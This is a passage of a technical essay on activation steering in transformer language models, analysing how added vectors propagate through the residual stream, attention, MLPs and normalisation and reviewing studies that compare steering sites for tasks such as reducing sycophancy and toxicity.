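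The width-two model from earlier shows where the approximation holds and where it fails. While its one neuron is active, the MLP subtracts the second coordinate from the first, multiplies (−0.5, 1) by the difference, and adds the result to the stream, so the rows of J are (−0.5, 0.5) and (1, −1). At the stream (1.5, 0.5) with v = (0, 1), we get Jv = (0.5, −1) and (I + J)v = (0.5, 0), which is exactly the change we found before. With v = (0, 2), the formula predicts a change of (1, 0). But the neuron's output can't go below zero, so the MLP adds nothing, and the block's result goes from (1, 1.5) to (1.5, 2.5), a change of (0.5, 1), which differs from the prediction in both size and direction. Steering vectors are often large enough for this to matter, so the product of Jacobians is more useful for understanding the possible effects of steering than for predicting the exact effect.

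### Four routes to the output

It helps to group the trillion terms by the kind of component that the vector passes through.

The skip path carries v directly to the unembedding. There it raises the logits of tokens whose unembedding vectors point the same way as v and lowers the logits of tokens whose vectors point the opposite way.

In an MLP, v shifts the input of every neuron. Some neurons become more active and others switch off, so the MLP adds a different weighted sum of its fixed output directions to the residual stream.

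An added vector v can affect attention by two routes. One is through the values, which are the vectors that a head copies from one position to another. The value matrix W_V is linear, so adding v to the stream at a position adds W_V·v to the value there. If we add v at every position, every value shifts by W_V·v. A head's attention weights sum to one, so its weighted average also shifts by W_V·v, whatever the weights are. The head's output to the stream therefore changes by a fixed vector, W_O·W_V·v, where W_O is its output matrix. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky et al., 2026) derives this result for a model without normalisation.

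The other attention route goes through the queries and keys, which determine where a head looks. Suppose v changes a query q to q + a and a key k to k + b. The score for that pair, which was q·k, becomes

q·k + q·b + a·k + a·b

If we add v at every position, q·b and a·b are the same for every key a given query could match. The softmax, which turns scores into weights that sum to one, ignores a constant added to all of them, so only a·k can change the attention pattern. Rotary position encodings partly break this cancellation because they rotate b by a different angle at each position. Still, this is one reason to expect that a vector added everywhere will act more by changing what heads copy than by changing where they attend.

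### From one token to the next

A vector added at a single token reaches later tokens through attention, as in the "I love dogs" example. If a head at a later token gives the steered token a weight of 0.3, that later token receives about 0.3·W_O·W_V·v from the head. The vector also changes the steered token's key, and this change does not cancel because the other keys stay the same. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes an experiment in which changing one stored value at one token was enough for a known later operation to use the new value.

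When a model generates text, it saves the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. A vector's effect can therefore outlast the hook that added it. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* added vectors only while the model processed the prompt, and the change persisted through the cache as the model wrote its answer. Steering is still reversible, but someone who removes the hook in the middle of a conversation also has to recompute the cache to get the original model back.

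The words the model generates under steering become part of its input, so they also influence later computation, even in the layers below the injection point, which the vector does not affect directly.

### What normalisation does to the vector

Each layer reads a normalised copy of the stream, so we need to know how adding v changes that copy. Take a stream of (3, 4) and an RMSNorm with a learned scale of one. The root mean square is about 3.54, and dividing by it gives (0.85, 1.13). Now add v = (1, 0). The stream becomes (4, 4), its root mean square is 4, and the copy is (1, 1). The first coordinate of the copy has risen by 0.15, but the second has fallen by 0.13, although it is still 4 in the stream itself. So whenever a steering vector makes the stream longer, it weakens whatever else the stream contains in the copy that the next layer reads.

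The streams (3, 4) and (30, 40) have the same normalised copy, (0.85, 1.13). Adding (1, 0) to the stream raises the first coordinate of that copy by 0.15 for (3, 4) but only 0.018 for (30, 40). The vector has about an eighth of the effect on the second stream because that stream is ten times as long.

Both effects appear in the Jacobian of RMSNorm. For a small v, the normalised copy changes by approximately

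(v − (v·u)u)/r

where r is the root mean square of h and u is the vector of length one that points along h. Normalisation removes the part of v that points along the stream and divides the rest by r. If v pointed exactly along h, the next layer would see no change at all. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) makes a similar point about a new architecture whose layers see only the stream's direction. Writing along the stream there mostly makes it longer without turning it.

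When the added vector is much larger than the stream, it almost entirely determines the normalised copy that the next layer reads. For example, adding (100, 0) to (3, 4) gives a normalised copy of about (1.41, 0.05), and almost any other starting stream of that size would give nearly the same copy. The next layer can then hardly distinguish one input from another, which is probably part of the reason that strong steering produces incoherent text. It can't be the whole reason, because strong steering also distorts predictions when there is no normalisation. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which the vector goes straight to the unembedding without being normalised. As the strength increases, most tokens' probabilities still rise to a peak and then fall, until the model's predictions concentrate on a few tokens.

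### Strength relative to the stream

Since the effect depends on the length of the residual stream vector h, many researchers set the steering strength m relative to that length. The relevant ratio is m‖v‖/‖h‖, where v is the steering vector and the double bars denote a vector's length, or norm.

The stream's norm grows with depth, by an amount that varies a lot between models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed. A strength that works in one model, or at one layer, may therefore be far too weak or too strong in another. This growth also shrinks v's share of the stream as the skip path carries v along. If v starts at 20 percent of the stream's norm and the stream then grows by a factor of 4.4, v ends at less than 5 percent. It keeps its influence only to the extent that later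 layers respond to it and add to its effect.

The learned scales of the normalisation steps also change with depth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that these scales grow and rotate from layer to layer along a largely shared path in 16 pretrained language models. Larger scales multiply v and the rest of the stream alike, so they don't restore v's share of the layer's input unless v happens to lie in coordinates with unusually large scales.

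The vision adapter experiments set the strength in proportion to the mean norm, so the same setting makes the same relative change at every layer. But in some models the first token has a very large vector, which can inflate the mean. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that the norm at the first position peaks at 310 times the usual size at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, and at 11 times at layer 7 of Gemma-3-12B. If one token in a 100-token prompt has a norm of 310 and the other 99 have a norm of 1, the mean is about 4.1, so a strength set from it would be about four times too large for the other 99. Leaving out the first token or using the median avoids the problem.

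Another option is to compare the vector with changes that occur naturally. In one test, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* scales the vector to the size of the activation change between correct and shuffled examples of a task. This standard is stricter than a fraction of the norm, because a change of 20 percent of the norm may be small compared with the whole stream but still larger than any change the model normally encounters along that direction.

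### Which routes carry the effect?

Sinii and colleagues separated some of the routes in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They froze the models' weights and trained steering vectors with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Each training run produced one vector for the output of one block. They then measured average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, sampling each answer from the model's predicted probabilities.

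A vector added after the last block can affect the logits only directly, because no later blocks process it. In the Qwen model, such a vector still raised accuracy from 14.3 to 29.4 percent, mostly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues instead added "To" to the end of each prompt and left the model unsteered, accuracy rose by 10 or 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The vector adds the same amount to the logit of "To" at every position, but this changes the chosen word only where "To" was already fairly likely. In the Llama model, the last-block vector made "Step" more likely and raised accuracy only from 11.7 to 14.7 percent.

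A vector added just before the last block raised the Qwen model's accuracy to 36.9 percent. Sinii and colleagues inserted the vector at different points in that block to see what each part contributed. When they added it after the block, so that only the unembedding received it, much of the gain disappeared. When they added it between attention and the MLP, over half the gain remained in the Qwen model and about 70 percent in the Llama model. In the Qwen model, letting the vector also feed into the values of one particular attention head restored the rest of the gain, while letting it feed into the queries or keys of any single head did little.

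New vectors trained for the point between attention and the MLP reached 38.8 percent accuracy in the Qwen model and 19.9 percent in the Llama model, compared with 36.9 and 20.1 percent for the vectors added before attention. So these vectors can largely bypass attention without losing accuracy. This is good evidence for the end of the network, but researchers more often steer in the middle, where far more attention layers follow.

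In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced the effect of steering vectors from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B to the output. They studied a single behaviour, refusal, and added the vectors at every position. They compared steered and unsteered runs on the same text and used gradients to estimate how much each connection between two components contributed to the difference in the predicted words. About 10 percent of the connections were enough to recover 85 percent of the steering effect. The most important connections led to attention values, MLPs and the unembedding, and almost none led to queries or keys.

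They also blocked individual routes while the model generated text. The table shows the average loss of steering performance across the three models and two sets of prompts.

| What Cheng and colleagues blocked | Loss |
|---|---|
| All changes to attention patterns | 9% |
| All changes to attention values | 64% |
| Only the vector's direct effect on attention values | 47% |
| Only the vector's direct effect on MLP inputs | 45% |

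The losses add up to more than 100 percent because the routes overlap and affect one another. For instance, an MLP's response to the vector changes the values in later attention layers, so freezing the values also blocks part of the MLP's effect. The vector's direct effect on the values accounts for about three quarters of the loss from freezing them completely. Cheng and colleagues also extend the value-route derivation to include RMSNorm. Each head still adds a vector in a fixed direction, but its length now depends on the input.

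Vectors obtained in three different ways used much the same connections, with an overlap of around 90 percent or more, although the vectors' cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. The later layers seem to respond mainly to what the vectors have in common.

Both studies find that queries and keys matter little, and the algebra above partly explains why when a vector is added at every position. We should be more careful about vectors added at one token, where the change to the key doesn't cancel. The evidence from the middle of the network also covers only one behaviour and one layer per model, and Cheng and colleagues say they did not examine the MLPs in depth.

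### How far does the original direction survive?

Sinii and colleagues also tested whether an early vector turns into the vector they would have trained at a later block. For each token, they subtracted the unsteered stream from the steered one at every later block, then measured the cosine similarity between this difference and the average across tokens. If only the skip path mattered, the difference would be the same for every token and the similarity would be 1.

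In the Qwen model, the similarity of the vector's effect across tokens was at least 0.8 one block after the injection point. It then declined, and for vectors from the earliest blocks it fell to about 0.3 before rising again near the output. This is consistent with describing the effect as a product of (I + J) factors, since each Jacobian J depends on the token's own stream. The layers' responses gradually increase the differences between tokens, but a common direction remains.

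As the change made by the early vector passed through the model, it soon became almost perpendicular to the vector trained at the later block, so the early vector wasn't just turning into the later one. But by the final block, vectors from every earlier block had produced similar average changes, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75. The exception was the vector trained at the last block, with a similarity of about 0.21. Evidently, vectors with quite different directions can produce the same shift towards the right words, depending on which layers come after them.

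One result in this study shows how much normalisation can matter. Vectors added after blocks 23 and 24 of the Qwen model reached only about 21 percent accuracy, while those added after blocks 22 and 25 reached around 36 and 38 percent. Sinii and colleagues traced the problem to the normalisation at the start of block 25. When they trained the block-24 vector just after that step instead, accuracy recovered almost completely. Results can therefore differ a lot between neighbouring layers, and a rule such as "steer in the middle" won't avoid every bad layer.

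### Choosing the layer and the positions

The results of Subramani and colleagues suggested that a vector can be added at too early a layer, before the stream represents the relevant concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares how well a direction separates prompts with how well it steers in a 16-layer model. In layers 0 to 2, one direction separated two kinds of prompt with 65 to 88 percent accuracy, but adding a vector along it had no effect or a slightly negative one. In layers 8 to 15, both separation and steering worked well. The correlation between separation and steering was 0.945, so checking where a direction separates examples best is a sensible way to narrow the search for a layer, though the vector still needs to be tested there.

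*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) added a steering vector at layer 40, at every token position. The experimenters chose that layer because a probe was accurate there and in the surrounding layers, and because half the network remained to act on the vector.

*Line of Sight* (2025) supports the idea, which Panickssery and colleagues raised about Llama 2, that steering in late layers fails because the model has already used the relevant information. The paper reports that vectors added at image token positions, in a model that takes images, had less effect in deeper layers even when they were the same size. Growth of the stream could explain that result on its own, but the paper also reports that setting the image tokens' activations to zero badly damaged the model's descriptions in early layers and had a negligible effect after layer 12. By then, later text tokens had presumably copied the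 information they needed. Steering a token is useful only while something still reads from it, so the best position to steer depends on the layer.

Researchers disagree about how many layers to steer at once. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) describes a single layer as the traditional choice and cites more recent successes with several layers or all of them. Sinii and colleagues reached about 40 percent accuracy in the Qwen model with their best single-layer vector and 42.9 percent with vectors trained for all layers together. *First-Order Steering* (2026) reports that the benefit of steering every layer depends on the model.

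Steering at several layers can push the model too far because the residual stream sums the added vectors. If we add the same vector v with strength m at ten layers, the skip path alone delivers 10mv to the output, and the later layers respond to the growing total. A strength that suits one layer will therefore usually be too large for ten. Joint training can adjust the vectors to account for each other, but vectors computed separately at each layer may repeatedly push the model in the same direction.

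### Readable directions that do nothing

The width-two model shows how a direction can be readable and still fail to steer. Adding (1, 1) to the stream does not change the difference between the coordinates, which is all the MLP uses, so the MLP's output stays the same. If the unembedding also used only the difference, the model's output would not change either, even though a probe could read the sum of the coordinates perfectly.

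*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* has a useful test of this, because its directions come from the propagation formula. Let w be the vector that the unembedding uses to score the word "cat". To first order, adding v changes the score by

w·(I + Jₙ) ⋯ (I + J₁)v

We can combine everything to the left of v into a single vector g. For a given length of v, the score rises fastest when v points along g. The experimenters averaged such vectors over 23 images, and they call reading the stream with the averaged vectors a Jacobian lens. An older method, the logit lens, uses w itself, which amounts to leaving out every J and keeping only the skip path.

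They tested these directions in a version of GLM-5.2, a 743-billion-parameter language model, that they had adapted to take images. They showed it pictures of dogs and added the "cat" direction at the positions of the dog, at 0.2 times the mean activation norm there. In 22 to 24 of 24 trials, the score for "cat" overtook the score for "dog", and the model's answers changed to "cat". The model still reported the animal's colour correctly in 11 of 12 trials, so the vector hadn't wiped out everything else the model had encoded about the animal.

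Random directions of the same length changed at most one answer in 24, and so did w. This is strong evidence that the direct route contributed very little here and that the vector worked through the later layers. More surprisingly, the standard recipe, the difference of means between cat and dog images, also changed at most one answer. Adding the successful direction at the question's text tokens changed no answers, again showing how much position matters.

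In the three Qwen3 models, where we have already seen steering fail, the same tests changed at most one answer in 12, although the models had identified the animals correctly. The Jacobian lens also read the images only weakly in these models, so this is not a clear case of directions that are readable but useless for steering. The four models tested also differ in family, size and training, and the experimenters say that four are too few to separate these explanations.

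### Do later layers push back?

Under the propagation formula, a layer can partly or fully cancel the vector, because its response Jv can point against v. The MLP in the width-two model did this to (0, 1).

Cheng and colleagues found some sign of this in Gemma 2 2B, where one attention head strongly counteracted the steering. It added a vector that pointed away from words that other important heads promoted. They suggest that the model stores several concepts in overlapping directions, so a vector that activates one head usefully may also make another do the opposite. This would be a side effect and would not require a mechanism that detects steering.

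In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied a more visible kind of recovery. They asked five models everyday questions and steered them towards unrelated topics. The steering vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of features, called latents. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes began to write about the wrong topic, said it had made a mistake and returned to the question, while the vector was still active. It restarted in 7.4 percent of responses and improved its answer in 3.8 percent. The four smaller models improved in this way less than 1 percent of the time. No such restarts occurred in 7,892 trials without steering.

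Much of this recovery seems to come from the model reading its own text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, more often than the steered model did. But the text didn't explain everything, because under the same steering, the model stayed on topic better after correcting itself than after they gave it an on-topic opening of the same length. They also found 26 latents associated with the corrections. Setting these to zero reduced the restart rate from 7.4 to 5.5 percent, while zeroing random latents did not reduce it.

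Some later activity helps the model recover, but this isn't evidence that each layer gradually erases the vector. Recovery took place over many generated words and worked best in a narrow range of steering strengths, and the corrected answers still contained traces of the unwanted topic. A more direct test would measure the component of each layer's response along v and check whether it is negative more often than it is for ordinary changes of the same size.

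## Is the residual stream a better place to steer than attention or MLP outputs?

Adding a fixed vector to the residual stream is at least as flexible as adding one to attention or MLP outputs, because anything added to those outputs ends up in the stream. A good vector can still be easier to find in a narrower place. The choice of place matters more when the edit depends on the input.

### What each site can change

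The table lists five places in a block where researchers steer. "Pre-MLP" here means changing only the copy of the stream that the MLP reads, so the skip path does not carry the change.

| Site | Directions a fixed vector can add to the stream | First layer to respond | What an input-dependent edit can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention head | Usually 64 or 128 dimensions | The same block's MLP | That head's result |
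| Whole attention output | All | The same block's MLP | The sum of the heads' outputs |
| Pre-MLP | None directly | The same block's MLP | The MLP's input |
| Post-MLP | All | The next block | The MLP's output |
| Post-block | All | The next block | The whole stream |

To steer one head, researchers usually add a short vector u to the head's result before the output matrix. The head's strip of that matrix, W, then adds Wu to the stream. In the width-two model, the second head's strip is (−1, 1), so adding 0.5 to that head's result adds (−0.5, 0.5) to the stream. We could add (−0.5, 0.5) to the stream ourselves, between attention and the MLP, and everything afterwards would be the same. If we steer several heads in one block, their contributions sum to a single vector, so the stream can reproduce that edit too. (The match is only approximate in models such as Gemma 3, which normalise the attention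 output before adding it.)

A single head can't reproduce most stream edits. The second head in the example can only move the stream along (−1, 1).

Post-MLP and post-block steering are the same edit for a fixed vector v, since adding v to the MLP's output before or after that output joins the stream gives the same sum. They differ when the edit depends on the activation being changed. In the width-two model, the MLP adds (−0.5, 1) to a stream of (1.5, 0.5). Doubling the MLP's output gives a stream of (0.5, 2.5), while doubling the whole stream after the block gives (2, 3).

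### Steering and fine-tuning in a gated MLP

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed argument for post-block steering. It treats fine-tuning as the standard and works out which steering site can best imitate it.

Their analysis uses the gated MLP found in most recent models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. It has two input matrices instead of one:

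MLP(h) = W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

Here h is the MLP's input, φ is the non-linear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron has two inputs, one from g = W_g h and one from u = W_u h, and φ(g) acts as a gate that scales u. The neurons' activations are m = φ(g) ⊙ u, and W_d maps them back to width d.

Suppose we change h by a small amount Δh. The MLP's output then changes by approximately

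W_d[φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(g) ⊙ (W_u Δh)]

where φ′ is the slope of φ. If we leave h alone and fine-tune the three matrices by small amounts instead, the output changes by approximately

W_d[φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(g) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)] + ΔW_d m

The brackets have the same form. The last term, ΔW_d m, appears only for fine-tuning.

In an MLP with a single neuron, where h = 2, W_g = 1, W_u = 3, W_d = 1, and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged, g is 2, u is 6 and the output is 12. Adding 0.1 to h raises the output by about 1.2, with 0.6 coming through the gate g and 0.6 through u. Raising W_g by 0.05 and W_u by 0.15 produces the same two changes. But fine-tuning can also raise W_d by 0.1, which adds another 1.2.

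With one neuron, we could make up the difference by steering harder. This works less well in a real MLP, because pre-MLP steering can't change the neurons' output directions (the columns of W_d) as fine-tuning can. Post-MLP steering acts after W_d, so it can add the missing term directly, which is the first conclusion Adila and colleagues draw. The edit has to vary with m to match the term on every input, since a fixed vector can match it only on average.

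Adila and colleagues describe the missing term as the only difference between the two formulas, which seems to overstate how closely steering can match fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can set ΔW_g and ΔW_u separately, but steering uses one Δh for both, so changing the gate also changes the other input. To match fine-tuning exactly in a full-sized MLP, a pre-MLP edit would have to meet several times as many conditions as Δh has coordinates. The formulas are also first-order approximations, and they warn that the link may not hold when the changes are large.

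### How much can an MLP edit miss?

The paper then compares post-MLP with post-block steering. It defines an "oracle" edit as the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original model's. Adding this edit to the original activation makes the two equal, so it is a perfect result for practical methods to approach.

Adila and colleagues argue that an oracle placed around the MLP captures only the MLP's part of the change from fine-tuning and misses the changes to attention and the skip path. They tested one Llama model on Winogrande, where the model picks the right word to fill a gap, and found that the MLP's output was about 40 to 70 percent as large as the whole block's, depending on the layer. From this they conclude that post-MLP steering covers at most 70 percent of the change from fine-tuning.

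The measurement doesn't support such a precise conclusion. It compares the sizes of activations, but fine-tuning might change the small part a lot and the large part very little. The sizes of vectors also don't add up like shares of a total. If the MLP's output is (3, 0) and the rest of the stream is (0, 4), the sum has length 5, so the parts are 60 and 80 percent as long as the whole. And an edit to the MLP's output can make up for a change in attention, because both end up in the same sum. Adila and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a freely chosen edit can be identical at both sites.

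A better reason to prefer post-block steering is that an input-dependent edit there can use more information. In an extreme case they describe, W_d is zero, so the MLP always outputs zero. A post-MLP edit then receives the same input every time and can only add a constant, while a post-block edit can still respond to the rest of the stream.

Reading more can also be a disadvantage, because the post-block edit receives only the sum and may have to recover the MLP's part from it. For linear edits, which multiply what they read by a matrix, their Theorem 3.1 gives the error that remains when the best post-block edit imitates a given post-MLP edit. This error grows with how differently the two sites arrange the same set of examples, so it is large when the desired edit distinguishes examples that the whole stream does not.

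In a simple example, the stream has one coordinate and there are two tokens. The MLP outputs 1 at the first token and −1 at the second, and the rest of the stream is 1 at both, so the stream after the block is 2 and 0. We want to add a copy of the MLP's output, so the desired edits are 1 and −1. The post-block edit multiplies 2 and 0 by the same number. Multiplying by one half gives the desired 1 at the first token, but any multiplier gives 0 at the second, so half of the desired edit, measured in squared length, is missing. The theorem gives the same answer, because (2, 0) and (1, −1) are 45 degrees apart and the squared sine of that angle is one half. With more coordinates, the error is an average of such squared sines, weighted toward the stronger parts of the desired edit.

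Adila and colleagues say that the two patterns are unlikely to differ much when the skip connection is relatively small. But their measurement suggests that the MLP often supplies only about half of the block's output by size. The theorem therefore gives a condition under which post-block steering can replace post-MLP steering, but does not establish how often real models meet it.

### Close to full fine-tuning with few parameters

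For their experiments, Adila and colleagues trained a small adapter after every block, which changes the stream from h to

h + W₂W₁h

The matrix W₁ reduces h to a few numbers (eight in the main comparison), and W₂ maps these back to width d. The model's own weights stay frozen. Adding a non-linear function between the two matrices made little difference in models of 1.7 billion parameters or more.

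The experiments covered four models (Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B) and six tasks. The tasks were three question-answering or commonsense tests (BoolQ, Winogrande and ARC-Challenge), two mathematics tests (GSM8K and AQuA), and ListOps, which involves evaluating long nested expressions. The baselines were full fine-tuning, LoRA and ReFT, the family of trained representation edits that includes LoReFT.

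The adapters' average accuracy differed from that of full fine-tuning by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points, with about 0.04 percent as many trainable parameters. In the smallest Llama model, they fell short by an average of 0.2 points, compared with 2.2 for LoRA and 6.5 for ReFT. In the Gemma model, they fell short by 0.7 points, compared with 1.7 for LoRA and 10.9 for ReFT. In Qwen, LoRA beat full fine-tuning by 0.8 points and the adapters fell 0.9 short, but LoRA used ten times as many parameters as the adapters. The full fine-tuning figures come from single runs and the others are averages of five, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence that one method is better.

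The adapters also did well in two harder kinds of training. After instruction tuning on about 52,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B with linear adapters won 11.0 percent of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 11.5 percent after full fine-tuning, a difference about the size of the standard error. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 84.3 percent with linear adapters and 81.5 percent with LoRA.

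These are strong results for edits to the residual stream, but the edits depend on the input. The term W₂W₁h changes with h, so the adapter can push different tokens in different directions. The results therefore do not show that a constant steering vector does as well, and the constant vectors that Adila and colleagues trained separately usually performed further below full fine-tuning.

These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of the intervention site. ReFT edits the residual stream too, so its lower scores must have some other cause, possibly that it edited only certain prompt tokens or that it puts more constraints on its matrices. Adila and colleagues didn't report training the same adapter pre-MLP, post-MLP and post-block, and they say their experiments do not fully separate where to intervene from how.

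An indirect test compares constant post-block vectors with LoFiT, which trains vectors for attention heads. With equal numbers of parameters, the post-block vectors did better on average in both Llama models and slightly worse in Gemma and Qwen. Much of the gap in the larger Llama model came from Winogrande, where LoFiT scored 49 percent on questions with two options. LoFiT evidently failed to learn that task, so the comparison is weak evidence about attention heads in general.

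### What post-block steering can't separate

A post-block edit acts on the sum of the skip path and the MLP's output, so it can't act on them differently. Adila and colleagues illustrate this with a block that adds F(x) to x, where F leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The stream has two coordinates, and both x and F(x) lie along the first, so the block outputs (x + F(x), 0).

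Changing the MLP's output weights can rescale F(x) and copy some of it into the second coordinate. This leaves x unchanged and gives (x + aF(x), bF(x)) for any numbers a and b. A linear post-block edit gives (a(x + F(x)), b(x + F(x))), so it can rescale the total but can't change the balance between x and F(x).

Suppose we want the first coordinate to be the absolute value of x. For x = 2, the block outputs 4, so a post-block edit would have to multiply the output by 0.5. For x = −2, the block outputs −2, so the edit would have to multiply it by −1, and no single multiplier works for both inputs. Fine-tuning the MLP's output weights also fails, because F(−2) is zero and the result stays at −2 whatever the weights are.

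Combining a weight change with steering succeeds. We change the MLP's output weight from 1 to −2, so the block produces x − 2F(x), and then use steering to multiply the result by −1. This gives 2F(x) − x, which is 2 for both inputs. Adila and colleagues prove more generally that a block with both kinds of change can form almost any linear combination of its inputs and its MLP features, while some combinations are impossible with either kind alone.

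Post-block steering can change the skip path, but it isn't more expressive than post-MLP steering in every respect, because it can't treat the MLP's output separately. A post-MLP edit could rescale the MLP's output F(x) without changing x, which the skip path carries, just as fine-tuning the output weights does.

Adila and colleagues also trained LoRA and a post-block adapter at the same time. The two tended to learn the same directions, and the combination often did worse than the better of the two alone. They then forced the adapter to write only in directions perpendicular to LoRA's, which raised accuracy by up to 3.8 points over a single method. The largest gain seems to be on BoolQ in the smallest Llama model, where joint training reached 88.5 percent and LoRA alone reached 84.7.

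But a LoRA with twice the rank, and slightly more parameters than the combination, reached 88.4 percent on the same test. Across three models and three tasks, joint training beat this larger LoRA in five of nine cases, by at most 0.6 points, and lost by 5 points in one. The argument that the two kinds of change can do different things is sound, but most of the reported gain could come from the extra parameters.

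### The evidence for attention heads

Steering attention heads is about as old as steering the stream with differences of activations. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) shifted the outputs of a limited number of heads to make models more truthful. They used questions with answers labelled true or false to find heads whose activations distinguish the two, and a direction in which to shift each head's output. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an early chat version of Llama, from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. The paper also reports a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness.

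Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, compared attention heads with MLP outputs and the residual stream. They asked two small models questions from TruthfulQA, then replied to the answers with polite doubt, such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?". The sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model then changed to wrong ones.

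They trained linear probes at each site to tell conversations in which the model gave in from those in which it didn't. In Gemma 3 4B, the best probe on the residual stream was 99.6 percent accurate and the best on an MLP was 97.3 percent accurate. Among the heads, only a few in the middle layers had accurate probes. Genadi and colleagues then steered each site along its probe's direction, with these results:

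| What they steered | Sycophancy rate, Gemma 3 4B | Sycophancy rate, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Nothing, but with a prompt to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Selected heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Selected heads, random directions | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| MLP output | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| MLP output, random direction | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering attention heads clearly worked best in Llama, where steering the MLP or the residual stream along the probe's direction worked no better than adding a random direction to an MLP. The Gemma result is much weaker than it looks. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, which would mean steering the heads reduced changed answers from 35 out of 86 to 31 out of 90.

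The comparison also gives attention heads some advantages. Genadi and colleagues searched over both the steering strength and the number of heads, which could be in different layers, but they seem to have steered the residual stream at only one layer at a time. When they steered several MLP layers in Llama at a fixed strength, accuracy fell, perhaps only because the combined steering was too strong.

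Adding vectors to the residual stream can reproduce any fixed edit to the attention heads, so adding the equivalent vectors to Llama's stream after attention would reduce sycophancy just as much. The study therefore shows that probing the stream gave a worse vector than probing the heads, but not that the stream is a bad place to add one.

This is not too surprising, because the residual stream contains everything the model has computed so far, and a probe can use any consistent difference between the two sets of conversations. One such difference may be the apology the model typically makes when it gives in. An attention head's output contains far less, so a probe has fewer irrelevant differences to pick up.

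Genadi and colleagues offer another explanation. They found that the 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended mostly to the user's disagreement and the model's apology, and they suggest that steering reduces the model's attention to both. But adding a vector to a head's output doesn't change that head's attention pattern, because the head has already computed it. Any change in attention would have to happen in later layers, and the study doesn't measure it.

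The direction for resisting doubt differed from the direction for truth, with an average cosine similarity of −0.22 across heads. Steering Gemma towards truth using the method of Li and colleagues made its answers more accurate but had little effect on how often it gave in to doubt.

### Choosing heads by what they write

The more recent *LocUS* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) suggests that steering attention heads helps only if one chooses the right heads. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it compared ordinary difference-of-means vectors, added to the residual stream at every layer, with vectors for a few selected heads.

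To select heads for reducing toxicity, they collected words related to toxicity and took each word's vector from the unembedding. They then scored each head by how well a combination of a few of these vectors could reproduce its output. A head scores well if it writes in directions that make such words more or less likely. They kept the heads that scored at least two standard deviations above average, about 30 to 50 out of roughly 1,000. They then restricted each head's steering vector to the directions related to the chosen words.

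The table shows the percentage of toxic responses. "Heads chosen by probe" refers to the method of Li and colleagues, with the same number of heads.

| Model | Unsteered | Stream at every layer | Heads chosen by probe | Heads chosen by what they write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.7% | 6.0% | 10.2% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 24.1% | 4.2% | 33.2% | 2.6% |
| Llama 8B | 13.2% | 2.8% | 14.5% | 2.0% |

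Steering heads chosen by probe worked less well than steering the stream in all three models, and in two of them it made responses more toxic than no steering did. Steering heads chosen by what they write to the stream worked best, both here and in eight of the nine combinations of model and task overall. The other tasks were making film reviews negative and reducing sycophancy. The exception was sycophancy in the Llama model, which no method reduced noticeably. Tallini and colleagues explain that probes find heads in which a property is detectable, and there are far more of these than heads that write the property strongly to the stream.

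*What Does Activation Steering Control?* reports a similar result. In the Llama model it tested, the best probe on an attention head predicted the label with 78.5 percent accuracy on held-out data, but the selected intervention brought no improvement. A direction in a head can therefore predict a label without being useful for steering, as in the residual stream.

Steering the selected heads made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, which Tallini and colleagues measured by perplexity (higher is worse). When they steered Mistral to write negative film reviews, steering the stream reduced the share of positive reviews from 63 to 25 percent and barely changed perplexity, from 6.8 to 6.9. Steering the selected heads reduced the share to 1 percent but raised perplexity to 11.6. For each method, they used the strength with the largest effect that at most doubled perplexity and lowered the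 score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by no more than 1 percent. Steering the stream tends to lower the MMLU score first, while steering the heads tends to raise perplexity first, so a stricter limit on perplexity would have restricted steering the heads more.

The residual stream baseline may also not be the strongest available. It adds a separately computed vector at every layer, and steering at a single well-chosen layer might have worked better.

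### Reach and specificity

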